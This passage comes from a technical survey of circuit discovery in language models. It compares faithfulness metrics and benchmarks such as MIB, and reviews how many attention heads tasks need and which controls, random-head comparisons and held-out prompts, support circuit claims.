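The sizes tested are ℓ_1, ℓ_2 and so on. Each weight w_j is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. With MIB's ten sizes, the four circuits that keep at most 1% of the candidates get about 39% of the total weight, compared with about 1.4% in CPR.

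The formula also caps faithfulness at 1, so overshoot can neither make up for a shortfall nor lower the score. A circuit at 300% faithfulness therefore scores the same as one at 100%. CRS measures how early a ranking recovers the behaviour, and needs to appear alongside CMD if the aim is to explain the model.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the choice of summary can reverse a comparison between two rankings of the heads in Qwen3-1.7B on subject-verb agreement. Circuits built from one ranking recover the behaviour even at the smallest sizes, while circuits built from the other recover nothing until they keep about 1% of the heads, and then overshoot full recovery.

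| Summary | Early curve | Late, overshooting curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Overshoot partly explains the late curve's higher CPR, but not its slightly better CMD. Based on the two scores, the late curve has an overshoot of about 0.03 and a shortfall of about 0.02. The early curve has almost no overshoot and a shortfall of about 0.06, most of which must be at larger circuit sizes because the smallest ones contribute so little area. The late curve therefore scores better on CMD because it matches the model more closely when the circuit is large. A researcher trying to locate the behaviour in a few heads would want the early curve ranked higher.

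Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that CRS, averaged over fifteen combinations of models and tasks, was higher when they ranked heads by signed effect than by size alone. The average was 0.59 rather than 0.50 for exact patching of single heads, and 0.53 rather than 0.43 for EAP. A signed ranking recovers performance sooner because it puts helpful heads first, but it leaves out the heads that weaken the full model's answer.

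### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built MIB to let researchers compare ranking methods on the same prompts, models and scores. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are naming the recipient, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions in an easy and a hard set. Not every model can do every task, which leaves twelve model-task combinations. Researchers can submit circuits for scoring on a private test set. For the recipient task, this set contains names and objects absent from the public data.

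As in the greater-than experiments, heads and MLPs are both candidates. The replacement values come from altered prompts.

The table gives the CMD of several methods, where lower is better. All but the last rank connections.

| Method | GPT-2 small, recipient | Qwen2.5-0.5B, recipient | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
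| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients, whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Exact patching measures the effects that EAP and EAP-IG only estimate, yet it did much worse than both in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for it because it takes so much compute, which may partly explain the poor result. They also note that each connection's effect, measured separately, may not predict what happens when many are missing at once.

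Ranking whole components does poorly largely because MIB measures size by counting all of an included head's outgoing connections, even those the task doesn't need.

The rankings also depend on the replacement values. Circuits that EAP found in GPT-2 small had a CMD of 0.29 on the recipient task when EAP used averages and 0.03 when it used values from altered prompts. MIB tests every circuit with values from altered prompts, so part of the difference comes from using the same kind of replacement in the search and the test.

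Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for naming the recipient, which let them check whether a ranking puts the right connections first. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.71 and 0.81, while exact patching scored 0.28. The way MIB calculates CMD therefore does not fully explain the gradient methods' good results on that benchmark.

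Combining methods can help. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes an entry that merged three variants of EAP with a learned mask and had the best CPR and CMD on the leaderboard at the time.

### Matryoshka Attribution

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues introduced a mask-learning method that produces one ranking for all circuit sizes. Its name comes from Russian nesting dolls, because each circuit contains all the smaller ones. Training repeats these steps:

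1. Choose at random how many components to keep, k.
2. Convert the components' current scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher scores giving higher weights.
3. Run the model on an ordinary prompt, mixing each component's real output with its output on an altered prompt according to its weight.
4. Adjust the scores so that the logit difference increases.

Because k keeps changing, the method must rank the components in an order that works for both small and large circuits. It needs no separate penalty for keeping too many components.

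The version that ranks connections took first place on MIB's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. The area under the curve and below the 100% line cannot exceed 1, so at least 4.6 of the 5.6 must be overshoot. Overshoot must also account for most of the lead, since the two entries can differ by at most 1 below that line.

This happens because the training in step 4 increases the logit difference without limit, so components that oppose the right answer rank last. Faithfulness falls back to 100% only when these components are added to the circuit.

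Arora and colleagues recognize that CPR has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it. They therefore add a score called compactness, which uses accuracy instead of the logit difference. At each size, they count how often the circuit prefers the original prompt's answer to the altered prompt's answer, and then average over sizes on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-2 small on the recipient task, the two scores disagree about the rankings of connections:

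| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 2.02 | 0.90 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 10.59 | 0.74 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, trained more often on small circuits | 10.19 | 0.96 |

The standard version has more than five times the CPR of EAP-IG, but its smaller circuits choose the right name less often. Training more often on small circuits corrects this and lowers CPR only slightly. The method can therefore find compact circuits, but its CPR is not evidence that it has.

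Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the circuits released with Matryoshka Attribution to those from their own method, JuntaLearner, which ranks components by the damage from replacing sets of them. The comparison used rankings of whole components on MIB's twelve combinations. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. Summed over the twelve combinations, 1 − CMD was 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution and 9.1 for JuntaLearner, so their average CMDs were about 0.92 and 0.24.

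A CMD of 0.92 is worse than the 0.68 to 0.75 that Mueller and colleagues report for random rankings of connections, but it doesn't mean the ranking is worse than random. Circuits from a random ranking recover too little performance, while those from Matryoshka Attribution recover too much, and CMD penalizes both errors equally. On CRS, which doesn't penalize recovering too much, Matryoshka Attribution recovered performance earlier than JuntaLearner on MIB, even though JuntaLearner's developers designed the score. Matryoshka Attribution finds components that can produce the right answer, but places those that make the full model less certain of it late in the ranking.

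## How many heads other tasks and models need

Wang and colleagues recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference with 26 heads. In keep tests on other tasks and models, the count has ranged from a single head to well over a hundred. In the table, a pair means one head at one token position.

| Model and task | Heads kept | Positions | MLPs | Replacement for the other heads | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
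| GPT-2 small, naming the recipient | 26 of 144 (18%) | One per head | Live | Mean over three-name prompts | Ratio of logit differences | 87% |
| Llama-7B, saying what is in a box | 67 of 1,024 (7%) | 72 pairs | Live | Mean | Ratio of accuracies | 100% |
| GPT-2 small, one closing parenthesis | 1 of 144 (0.7%) | 1 pair | Live | Values from an altered prompt | Normalised logit | 96% |
| GPT-2 small, three closing parentheses | Up to all 144 | 1,264 pairs | Live | Values from an altered prompt | Normalised logit | 90% |
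| Gemma-2 9B, addition with answers one too high | 18 of 672 (3%) | None specified | Live (implied) | Values from an ordinary addition prompt | Normalised logit difference | 78% |
| Qwen3-4B, labelling sentences from examples | 79 of 1,152 (7%) | Last position only | Live (implied) | Values from a prompt with the same labels | Ratio of margins | 49% or 59%, depending on the labels |
| Qwen3-4B, same task | 189 of 1,152 (16%) | Last position only | Live (implied) | Values from a prompt with the same labels | Ratio of margins | 262% or 211% |

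The scores in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the rows. The MLPs kept running in every experiment, so none of these results shows attention heads doing a task by themselves.

### The same heads in a model and its fine-tuned versions

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in which box. Each prompt describes seven objects in seven boxes labeled with random letters, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". The model gives the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven.

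They worked backward from the output with path patching, as Wang and colleagues had, and found four groups of heads. The largest group works at the last token, where its heads find the right object by its place in the list, attend to it and copy it. A second group, at the box label in the question, works out that place from information that a third group collects where the label first appears. A fourth group passes the result on to the last token.

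Path patching ranks heads but doesn't set a cutoff, so Prakash and colleagues chose to start with 90 heads, which they then pruned to 72. They dropped a head if removing it changed the circuit's accuracy by less than 1% when some other heads from its group were already missing, and they kept only heads that help with the task. Some of the 72 are the same head at different positions, so the circuit has 67 different heads.

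With all other heads replaced by their average outputs, the circuit was right on 66% of 500 prompts, the same as the full model. Random sets with the same number of heads at each position were right 0% of the time. That is worse than guessing among the seven objects, so with the random sets the model probably named things that were not in any box.

The same 72 pairs also work in three models that other training runs produced from Llama-7B:

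| Model | Further training | Full model | Llama-7B's circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with small add-on matrices | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all parameters | 82% | 72% | 88% |

In the two arithmetic models, these heads did better than all of Llama-7B. Prakash and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the heads that fetch the object. When they copied those heads' outputs from an arithmetic model into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to that of the arithmetic model. But the copied outputs also depend on what the arithmetic model's earlier heads and MLPs computed, so the improvement may have begun in those earlier components.

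A separate search in Goat-7B found a circuit of 175 pairs that recovered 99% of that model's accuracy. In Llama-7B, the same 175 pairs reached 77% accuracy, compared with 66% for the full model. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the test removed negative heads from Llama-7B.

This makes the smaller circuit's perfect score less impressive. If 175 pairs can reach 77% in Llama-7B, the 72 pairs must be missing some heads that help, and the full model must contain others that hurt. The smaller circuit omits some of both, and the effects happen to cancel, much as they did in the naive circuit that Wang and colleagues tested.

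The sizes of the two circuits are also hard to compare, because Prakash and colleagues began with 90 candidates in Llama-7B and 200 in Goat-7B. Pruning removed 20% of the first set and about 12% of the second, so the final sizes mostly reflect the starting sizes. Prakash and colleagues conclude from the circuit sizes that fine-tuning added components, but better evidence for this is that the original circuit falls nine points short of Goat-7B's full accuracy.

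Only 54 of the 72 pairs appear in the same role in Goat-7B's circuit, although each circuit works well in both models. More than one set of heads can therefore pass the test, so 72 is the size of one such set, not the number of heads the task requires.

### From one head to thousands on almost the same task

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can close parentheses in a line of code. The model should produce one closing parenthesis after "print(819", two after "print(str(819", and four after the hardest prompts. All the models they studied have a single token for each number of closing parentheses from one to four, so the model has to choose the right token instead of writing the parentheses one by one.

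They ranked head-position pairs by the effect of patching each one alone. The replacement values came from a prompt with an extra opening parenthesis, which changes the right answer. They then kept the highest-ranked pairs and all MLPs, and replaced every other head output. The table shows how many pairs each model needed to reach a score of about 90% or more.

| Model | Heads in the model | One parenthesis | Two | Three | Four |
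|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 1 | 1 | 1,264 | – |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 15 | 11 | 3,454 | – |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 18 | 4,902 | 6,748 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 10 | 8,179 | – | – |
| Llama-2 7B | 1,024 | 9 | 24 | 50 | – |
| CodeLlama 7B | 1,024 | 31 | 23 | 5 | 152 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 6 | 5 | 146 | 157 |

A dash means that the model almost never gave the right answer, so there was no behaviour to explain.

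The GPT-2 small circuit, which has a single pair, scored 96%. Only heads can bring information about the opening parenthesis to the end of the prompt, so the circuit needs at least one head at the last position. One appears to be enough, because the token vectors and the MLPs still process the original prompt at every position.

For three parentheses, the 1,264 pairs average nearly nine positions for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, in prompts of only about 13 tokens. Every head has the same output on both prompts before the first token that differs, so replacing those outputs changes nothing. The 1,264 pairs may therefore include almost every pair that could have affected the score. If so, the test did not find a circuit for this case, even though faithfulness was 90%.

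A model can need fewer pairs to close more parentheses. CodeLlama needs 23 pairs to close two parentheses and 5 to close three. Models that do the task equally well can also need very different numbers of pairs. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large both close two parentheses correctly every time, but one needs a single pair and the other needs 4,902.

Part of the variation may come from the ranking. Rai and colleagues measured each pair's effect separately, so a pair that matters only in combination with others can rank low, and the circuit then has to include every pair ranked above it. A different search might find a much smaller working set. The score also can't show whether a circuit favors the right token more strongly than the full model does. It compares the right token's logit with the highest logit in the vocabulary, and Rai and colleagues used only prompts that the full model gets right,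 so no circuit can score above 100%.

The number of heads needed depends heavily on what is being measured. Rai and colleagues converted the output of one CodeLlama head directly into logits and compared the four parenthesis tokens. The head ranked the correct token first almost every time for all four kinds of prompt, whereas the full model averaged 96%. Yet CodeLlama needed 152 pairs to recover its performance on four parentheses. A single head's output can contain the answer when the rest of the model supplies its input, but the keep test has to preserve that input too.

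Some heads can also promote the right answer in a model that gets the task wrong. GPT-2 XL never closed three or four parentheses correctly. When Rai and colleagues multiplied the outputs of ten reliable heads by a constant of at most 2, its accuracy rose to about 100% on both tasks. These heads were already pushing the model towards the right token, but other components had a stronger effect.

### A score of 78% that favours the wrong answer

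The tests on off-by-one addition used a normalised score. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* gives Gemma-2 9B examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". The model can continue the pattern with 7 or give the ordinary sum, 6. The paper aims to explain only the extra step of adding one, so it compares each prompt with a matching one in which the example sums are correct.

The circuit has 18 of the model's 672 heads. Eight of them detect, at each answer in the examples, that it differs from the expected sum. Six carry this information to the final equals sign, and four in the last layers appear to combine it with the rest of the calculation. The six heads in the middle add one through their combined effect, not individually. For instance, one raises the logit of the next number, and another raises the logits of all digits larger than the ordinary sum.

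The score uses the logit of the ordinary sum minus the logit of the shifted answer. This difference averages 7.17 on prompts with correct examples and −1.26 on prompts with shifted ones. When only the circuit's heads run normally on the shifted prompts, it is 0.56:

recovery = (7.17 − 0.56) ÷ (7.17 + 1.26) = 78.4%

The zero point makes sense because the two prompts end in the same tokens. If every head took its values from the prompt with correct examples, the computation at the final equals sign would be the same as in a run on that prompt, and the model would give the ordinary sum.

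The circuit recovers 78.4% of the shift in the model's preference, but on average it still favours the ordinary sum, 6, over the shifted answer, 7. Its average difference is 0.56, and a positive difference means that the ordinary sum is ahead. On this scale, a circuit has to recover more than 85% of the shift before it favours the shifted answer on average.

The paper then added other heads one at a time and found six that each raised the score by more than 1.5 percentage points. All six had fallen below the 2% threshold of the original search. Including them brings the total to 24 heads and the score to 89%, which corresponds to a logit difference of about −0.3, in favor of the shifted answer. A seventh head stood out because it lowered the score, and adding it to the 24 reduces the score to 82% and returns the average preference to the ordinary sum.

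A single negative head thus determines which answer the circuit prefers. The difference between 82% and 89% is enough to change the preferred answer because the full model's preference for the shifted answer is weak compared with its usual preference for ordinary sums. Most of the score's range therefore covers the change from a strong preference for 6 to no preference.

### A circuit for learning from examples

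Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, described a much larger set of heads for in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's parameters. Their prompts list sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. The model cannot have memorized the answer in training, because the labels mean nothing outside the prompt.

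The main model is Qwen3-4B, in the version that has had no training to follow instructions. It has 36 layers of 32 heads. Gao and Gao describe the following steps:

1. In the middle layers, about twenty "writer" heads copy the class of each example sentence, such as complaint or compliment, to the position of its label.
2. At the arrow after the new sentence, which is the last position in the prompt, two heads write out the class of that sentence.
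3. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare this class with the classes stored at the labels, and copy the labels that match.
4. "Copier" heads in the last six layers, along with late MLPs, turn the result into logits.

Two more groups of heads adjust the process. Some early heads detect whether any label has occurred twice, and this signal makes the reader heads attend to the labels instead of the start of the prompt. About two dozen "brake" heads make the model less likely to output the label that appeared most recently. Without these negative heads, the model tends to repeat that label.

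The score is the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. For single-token labels, this equals the logit difference. Gao and Gao give the margin in nats (natural logarithm units), so a margin of 2 nats means the right label is about seven times as likely as the wrong one. They report results separately for symbols such as "foo" and "bar" and for rarer words such as "zorp" and "quil".

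In the keep test, Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of all unnamed heads, but only at the last position. All 1,152 heads ran as usual at every earlier position, so the right classes were already stored with the labels. The test thus checks whether the named heads can look up the answer once the rest of the model has prepared it. The named set includes the writers and the heads that detect repeated labels, but these heads work mainly at the labels, where no outputs were replaced. The test therefore provides little evidence about that work, for which Gao and Gao rely on other experiments.

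### When the replacement makes every set look equally bad

Gao and Gao first ran the test with 67 named heads, replacing the others with their average outputs over ordinary text. The named heads did no better than a random set of the same size, or than replacing all heads. The three results were within 0.04 nats of each other with rare-word labels and within 0.09 with symbols, where the named heads did worst.

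The comparison sets suggest that the problem was the replacement values, not the choice of heads. Every set performed like an empty one, so the test could not be used to distinguish good heads from bad. A researcher with only the circuit's own score might have concluded that the heads were wrong. The replacement values were averages over ordinary text, which were 2.5 times as far from the heads' actual outputs as averages over the task's own prompts. More than a thousand heads received these values at once, which probably gave the late layers an input unlike any in training.

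Values from the task's own prompts solved this problem, but the first version of that test contained an error. The prompts come in pairs with the same sentences and different labels, and heads outside the circuit were given values from the other prompt in the pair, so they still carried the right class for the new sentence. With symbol labels, a circuit of 79 heads scored 0.49 nats above the intact model. When Gao and Gao instead took the values from a different prompt with the same labels, the circuit scored 0.28 nats below the intact model. The intact margin was only 0.55 nats, so the circuit's score fell from 189% of that margin to 49%.

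The error can also lower a circuit's results. In another set of prompts, the neighbouring prompt had the same sentences with the two labels exchanged, so the replacement values pointed to the wrong answer. Correcting this raised the results for some circuits. Gao and Gao explain the mistake in an appendix and use the corrected replacements for their main comparisons.

### Two ways to compute "about 60%"

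The 79-head circuit is the original 67 heads plus 12 that Gao and Gao added after removing heads one at a time. They state that it keeps "about 60%" of the margin with both kinds of label. They report most results as changes from the intact model, so the margins in the table are the intact margin plus those changes. All of these runs used replacement values from another prompt with the same labels.

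| Heads running at the last position | Symbols: margin | Plain ratio | Normalised | Rare words: margin | Plain ratio | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 100% | 100% | 1.14 | 100% | 100% |
| 189 | 1.44 | 262% | 229% | 2.40 | 211% | 233% |
| 79 | 0.27 | 49% | 59% | 0.67 | 59% | 51% |
| None | −0.14 | −25% | 0% | 0.19 | 17% | 0% |

For 79 heads, the plain ratio is 59% with rare words and 49% with symbols. Normalising against the run without any heads changes these to 51% and 59%, because in that run the right label scores slightly higher than the wrong one with rare words and slightly lower with symbols.

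"About 60%" is therefore at the upper end of these figures. Replacing the other heads with averages over prompts with the same labels gives higher plain ratios of 60% for symbols and 77% for rare words. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the loss with symbols runs from 0.09 to 0.50 nats, so the circuit could be keeping from 9% to 84% of that margin.

### 189 heads that more than double the margin

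Gao and Gao later added 110 heads that matter when the labels are ordinary words. With the resulting 189 heads, the circuit's margin is 1.44 nats for symbols and 2.40 nats for rare words. These margins are 0.89 and 1.26 nats higher than the intact model's, and more than twice as large.

The circuit contains the two dozen heads that the paper names as brakes, but many of the unnamed heads act as weaker brakes. Removing the remaining heads in layers 20 to 27 raises the margin by 0.40 nats for symbols and 0.99 nats for rare words. Removing those in layers 28 to 35 raises it by 0.35 and 0.65 nats, respectively.

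Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the lookup happens, because removing the other heads there no longer lowers the margin. This supports the claim that the 189 heads are enough to find the right label, given the classes stored at earlier positions, but not that they reproduce the model's behaviour. The 189-head circuit is further from the intact margin than the 79-head circuit, and further even than the run with no heads, which misses it by 0.69 nats for symbols and 0.95 for rare words.

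Results in two other models are similar but less extreme. In SmolLM3-3B, 122 of the 576 heads together exceed the intact model's margin by 0.87 nats for symbols and 1.01 nats for rare words. In Llama-3.2-3B, 163 of the 672 heads together exceed it by only 0.03 nats for symbols but by 0.75 nats for rare words.

### Ordinary words need more heads than arbitrary ones

The 110 additional heads came from a version of the task in which the labels describe the classes. Sentences about animals might have the label "animal" and sentences about food the label "food". In half of the prompts, Gao and Gao exchanged the two words, so that following the examples meant calling animals "food". This let them separate two influences on the margin:

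R = (margin with natural labels + margin with exchanged labels) ÷ 2

P = (margin with natural labels − margin with exchanged labels) ÷ 2

R measures how strongly the model follows the examples, and P measures how strongly it follows the meaning of the words. In Qwen3-4B, the two margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, so R was about 2.9 and P about 2.5.

When the labels were familiar words such as "animal", the heads that Gao and Gao had identified using arbitrary labels kept only about a quarter of R. A circuit of 189 heads kept about 94%, and the loss was small enough to be due to chance. The steps of the lookup had not changed. Many of the added heads attended to the labels in the same way when the labels were arbitrary, but they had little effect. Gao and Gao suggest that many more heads can copy a familiar word than an arbitrary one.

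The same 189 heads also work in a version of Qwen3-4B trained further to follow instructions, where R is 7.30 nats and they keep 79% of it. Llama-7B's circuit gave a similar result in the arithmetic models. In both cases, the original heads still account for most of the behaviour, but a noticeable part of the stronger performance depends on other heads.

The MLPs also matter more when the labels are ordinary words. Gao and Gao include a late group of MLPs in their circuit. Removing the other MLPs worsened performance by 1.1 nats with symbols and 3.8 nats with natural labels. The keep test left these other MLPs running, so its result for the 189 heads includes their contribution.

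### Two circuits with 7% of the heads

The circuit for objects in boxes and the smaller circuit for labelling sentences both contain about 7% of their model's heads, but they passed very different tests. Prakash and colleagues kept 72 head-position pairs and overwrote all other head outputs, more than 99% of the total. Gao and Gao overwrote heads at only one position, which is about 0.6% of the head outputs in a prompt of 149 tokens, the length of one of their examples.

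Recovering 100% of the accuracy in the first test is much stronger evidence that a small fraction of the attention heads can perform the task, because in the second test any number of heads could have prepared the information at earlier positions. If Gao and Gao had also replaced the heads outside the circuit at the example sentences and their labels, the circuit would probably have needed more heads or recovered less.

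Testing only the last position separates looking up the answer from preparing the information and makes a failure easier to trace. But the number of heads it gives applies only to the lookup.

### Many weak heads

Gao and Gao offer a reason why the lookup needs so many heads. If no head adds more than β nats directly to the margin, then the number of heads n that it takes to produce a margin M is at least:

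n ≥ M ÷ β

In Qwen3-4B, replacing the new sentence with one from the other class changed the margin by 1.33 nats. Fourteen heads supplied half of the direct change, and it took 46 to supply 80%. No head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads, assuming the MLPs contribute nothing.

The bound explains why a circuit of two or three heads could not work, but it is far below 79 or 189. It also doesn't show whether the heads do the same thing or different things. Gao and Gao tested this by removing 17 of the 20 strongest readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 nats for rare words and 0.50 for symbols. If the only problem were weak output, amplifying the remaining three heads should have restored the margin. Multiplying their outputs by four still left it 0.46 nats below normal for rare words and 0.44 for symbols, and multiplying by eight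 made the loss worse. The missing heads evidently supplied information that the remaining three did not have, which seems to conflict with the paper's earlier statement that weak output alone explains the large number of heads.

Weak heads are also hard to find one at a time. Gao and Gao removed each of the 640 heads in the first 20 layers separately, again only at the last position, and 636 of the removals changed the margin by less than 0.02 nats. They added four heads from these layers to the circuit. Removing all the remaining unnamed heads in those layers together still reduced the margin for rare words by 0.29 nats, or about a quarter. This part of the behaviour is spread over hundreds of heads, so no short list accounts for it.

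The number of heads that matter does not rise steadily with model size. Gao and Gao removed heads one at a time from the upper half of four Qwen3 models and counted those whose removal measurably lowered the margin. They found 70 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 48 in the 1.7-billion, 89 in the 4-billion and 103 in the 8-billion. They searched 288 heads in each of the two smaller models and 640 in each of the two larger ones, so the share of heads that mattered was highest in the smallest model. The strongest single head, however, accounted for 22% of the margin in the smallest model and 15% in the largest.

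## Comparison with random heads and fresh prompts

Random sets of heads kept none of Llama-7B's accuracy when the task was to name what was in a box, but they kept more than half of the accuracy in the SQL experiments of Harrasse and colleagues. A recovery of 80% would therefore be strong evidence for the chosen heads in the first experiment but weak evidence in the second. To interpret a recovery percentage, researchers have to run the same test on other sets of heads. They also have to score the chosen heads on new prompts, because a search through many heads will pick some that did well by luck.

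### What each comparison set rules out

| Comparison set | Explanation it rules out if the circuit does much better | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| No heads (the empty circuit) | The MLPs, token vectors and replacement values produce the score without any heads | Any set of heads would do |
| Random heads, same number | Any set of this size would do | Any heads from the same layers or positions would do |
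| Random heads, same number in each layer | Any heads from these layers would do | A similar set from these layers would do as well |
| Random heads, same number at each position | Any heads running at these positions would do | Any heads from the same layers would do |
| Copies of the circuit with some parts exchanged | Those parts are interchangeable with others | A very different circuit would do as well |

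Small random circuits are usually easy to beat. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), circuits in four models were compared with random sets of connections at the smallest size where the circuits reached 85% faithfulness. The circuits scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher, so the random sets scored about zero or below. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 copying circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. A few randomly chosen connections probably seldom form an unbroken path from the prompt to the answer, so beating them is only a minimum requirement.

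Random circuits can score above zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that they reach a faithfulness of about 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions, so a score of 0.2 there doesn't distinguish a circuit from a random one.

*The Point of No Return* (2026) uses random heads to control for arbitrary disturbance. It also uses layer-matched heads as a control because some layers are more sensitive than others.

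In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested the effect of removing attention heads from Pythia-410M. The model read sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and answered whether more of them supported one state than the other. It was right 77% of the time. Zeroing eight chosen heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while zeroing layer-matched random sets, which had the same number of heads in each layer, lowered it by 0.8. In further tests, they also drew comparison heads whose outputs were similar in size to those of the chosen heads, because removing a large output may disturb the model more, whatever the head does.

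Comparison with random heads can also weaken the case for a proposed set. When Gao and Gao removed six of their named writer heads, it had no larger effect than removing six random heads from the same layers. They therefore describe the writers as a population of about twenty heads rather than a few essential ones.

The most demanding comparison is with edited copies of the circuit itself. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, swapped between one component and 75% of the components in published circuits for others, keeping the size the same. They scored faithfulness on 100 prompts and checked on 100 others how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. On the task of naming the recipient, they compared the published circuit with each edited copy. The circuit that did worse on the new prompts had the higher faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs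 when the replacement values were resampled, and in 33.9% when they were averages. The check on new prompts always used resampling, which probably explains part of the difference. A circuit can therefore be far better than random sets and still be hard to distinguish from edited copies of itself.

### Choosing heads on some prompts and scoring them on others

Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matters for a task, and that each head's measured effect is only random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The five heads with the largest measured effects will still average about 0.11 on the prompts used to choose them, but about zero on new prompts.

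Statisticians call using the same data to choose a question and to answer it "double dipping" (*Inference conditional on selection*, 2026). It overstates significance and produces too many false positives (*Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference*, 2026). The simplest remedy is to set some prompts aside before the search. Another is to require stronger evidence by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) suggests. A 5% limit then becomes about 0.035% for each of 144 heads.

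New prompts from the same templates protect against luck, but they don't show whether the circuit works when the wording changes. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the number of people or the kind of words. For each variant, they found a circuit on 600 prompts and kept 200 others for testing. They then tested 136 pairs of variants in three models:

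- In 43 pairs, each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit.
- In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did.
- In 7 pairs, neither did.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Testing it only on new prompts about the first object would not have revealed this failure.

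A second search may also find a different circuit, even when the first circuit scores well on new prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset and found that the circuits varied considerably. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a ranking method whose circuits overlap at least as much as those from EAP-IG and are about as faithful. Circuits varied less in the animacy experiments, where those from three different sets of prompts shared 80% to 100% of their combined connections.

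### Removing single heads from GPT-2 small

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used both kinds of control to test claims about single heads in GPT-2 small. The model had to continue a repeated sequence of four common words, producing w4 after "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3". Huang removed heads by setting their outputs to zero, so the experiment measures how much performance drops when a head is removed, not how much a few heads can recover when the others are removed.

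The study began with a coding error that Huang found in an existing program. Each layer of GPT-2 small joins the outputs of twelve heads, 64 numbers each, and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. To remove one head, a program has to zero that head's 64 numbers before the multiplication. The faulty program zeroed 64 numbers after it, when each number was already a sum of contributions from all twelve heads, so it erased a small part of every head's output and did not fully remove any of them.

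Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads. The measured effects were almost uncorrelated between versions (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The faulty version still gives plausible numbers, so an experimenter could easily miss the mistake. With the same error, a keep test would never isolate the chosen heads.

#### Floor and ceiling effects

Huang used sums of two numbers from 1 to 20 as a control task. GPT-2 small got 0.0% of the sums and 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so accuracy was a poor measure for both tasks.

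When accuracy is already 0.0%, removing a head could make the model even less likely to give the right sum, but accuracy can't fall any further (a floor effect). Near 100%, accuracy can fall, but removing a head may make the model much less confident and still leave the right word in first place (a ceiling effect).

If Huang had compared the two tasks by accuracy, any head that mattered for copying would have looked specific to copying, because accuracy on arithmetic was already too low to fall further. Accuracy causes similar problems in tests that keep only a few heads. If the full model is at the floor, there is no performance to recover, and if it is at the ceiling, a circuit can match its accuracy while giving the correct answers much lower probability.

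Huang therefore measured the log probability of the right answer, which could fall as well as rise on both tasks. It averaged −0.83 nats for copying (a probability of about 44%) and −7.44 nats for arithmetic (about 0.06%).

#### A real effect, but not clearly a specific one

Huang used 100 copying prompts to choose the five heads whose removal did the most damage, and another 100 to test them. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 layer-matched sets that excluded the chosen heads. The table gives the average loss in log-probability, in nats, from removing one head at a time. DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 small, has 72 heads.

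| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads, new copying prompts | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
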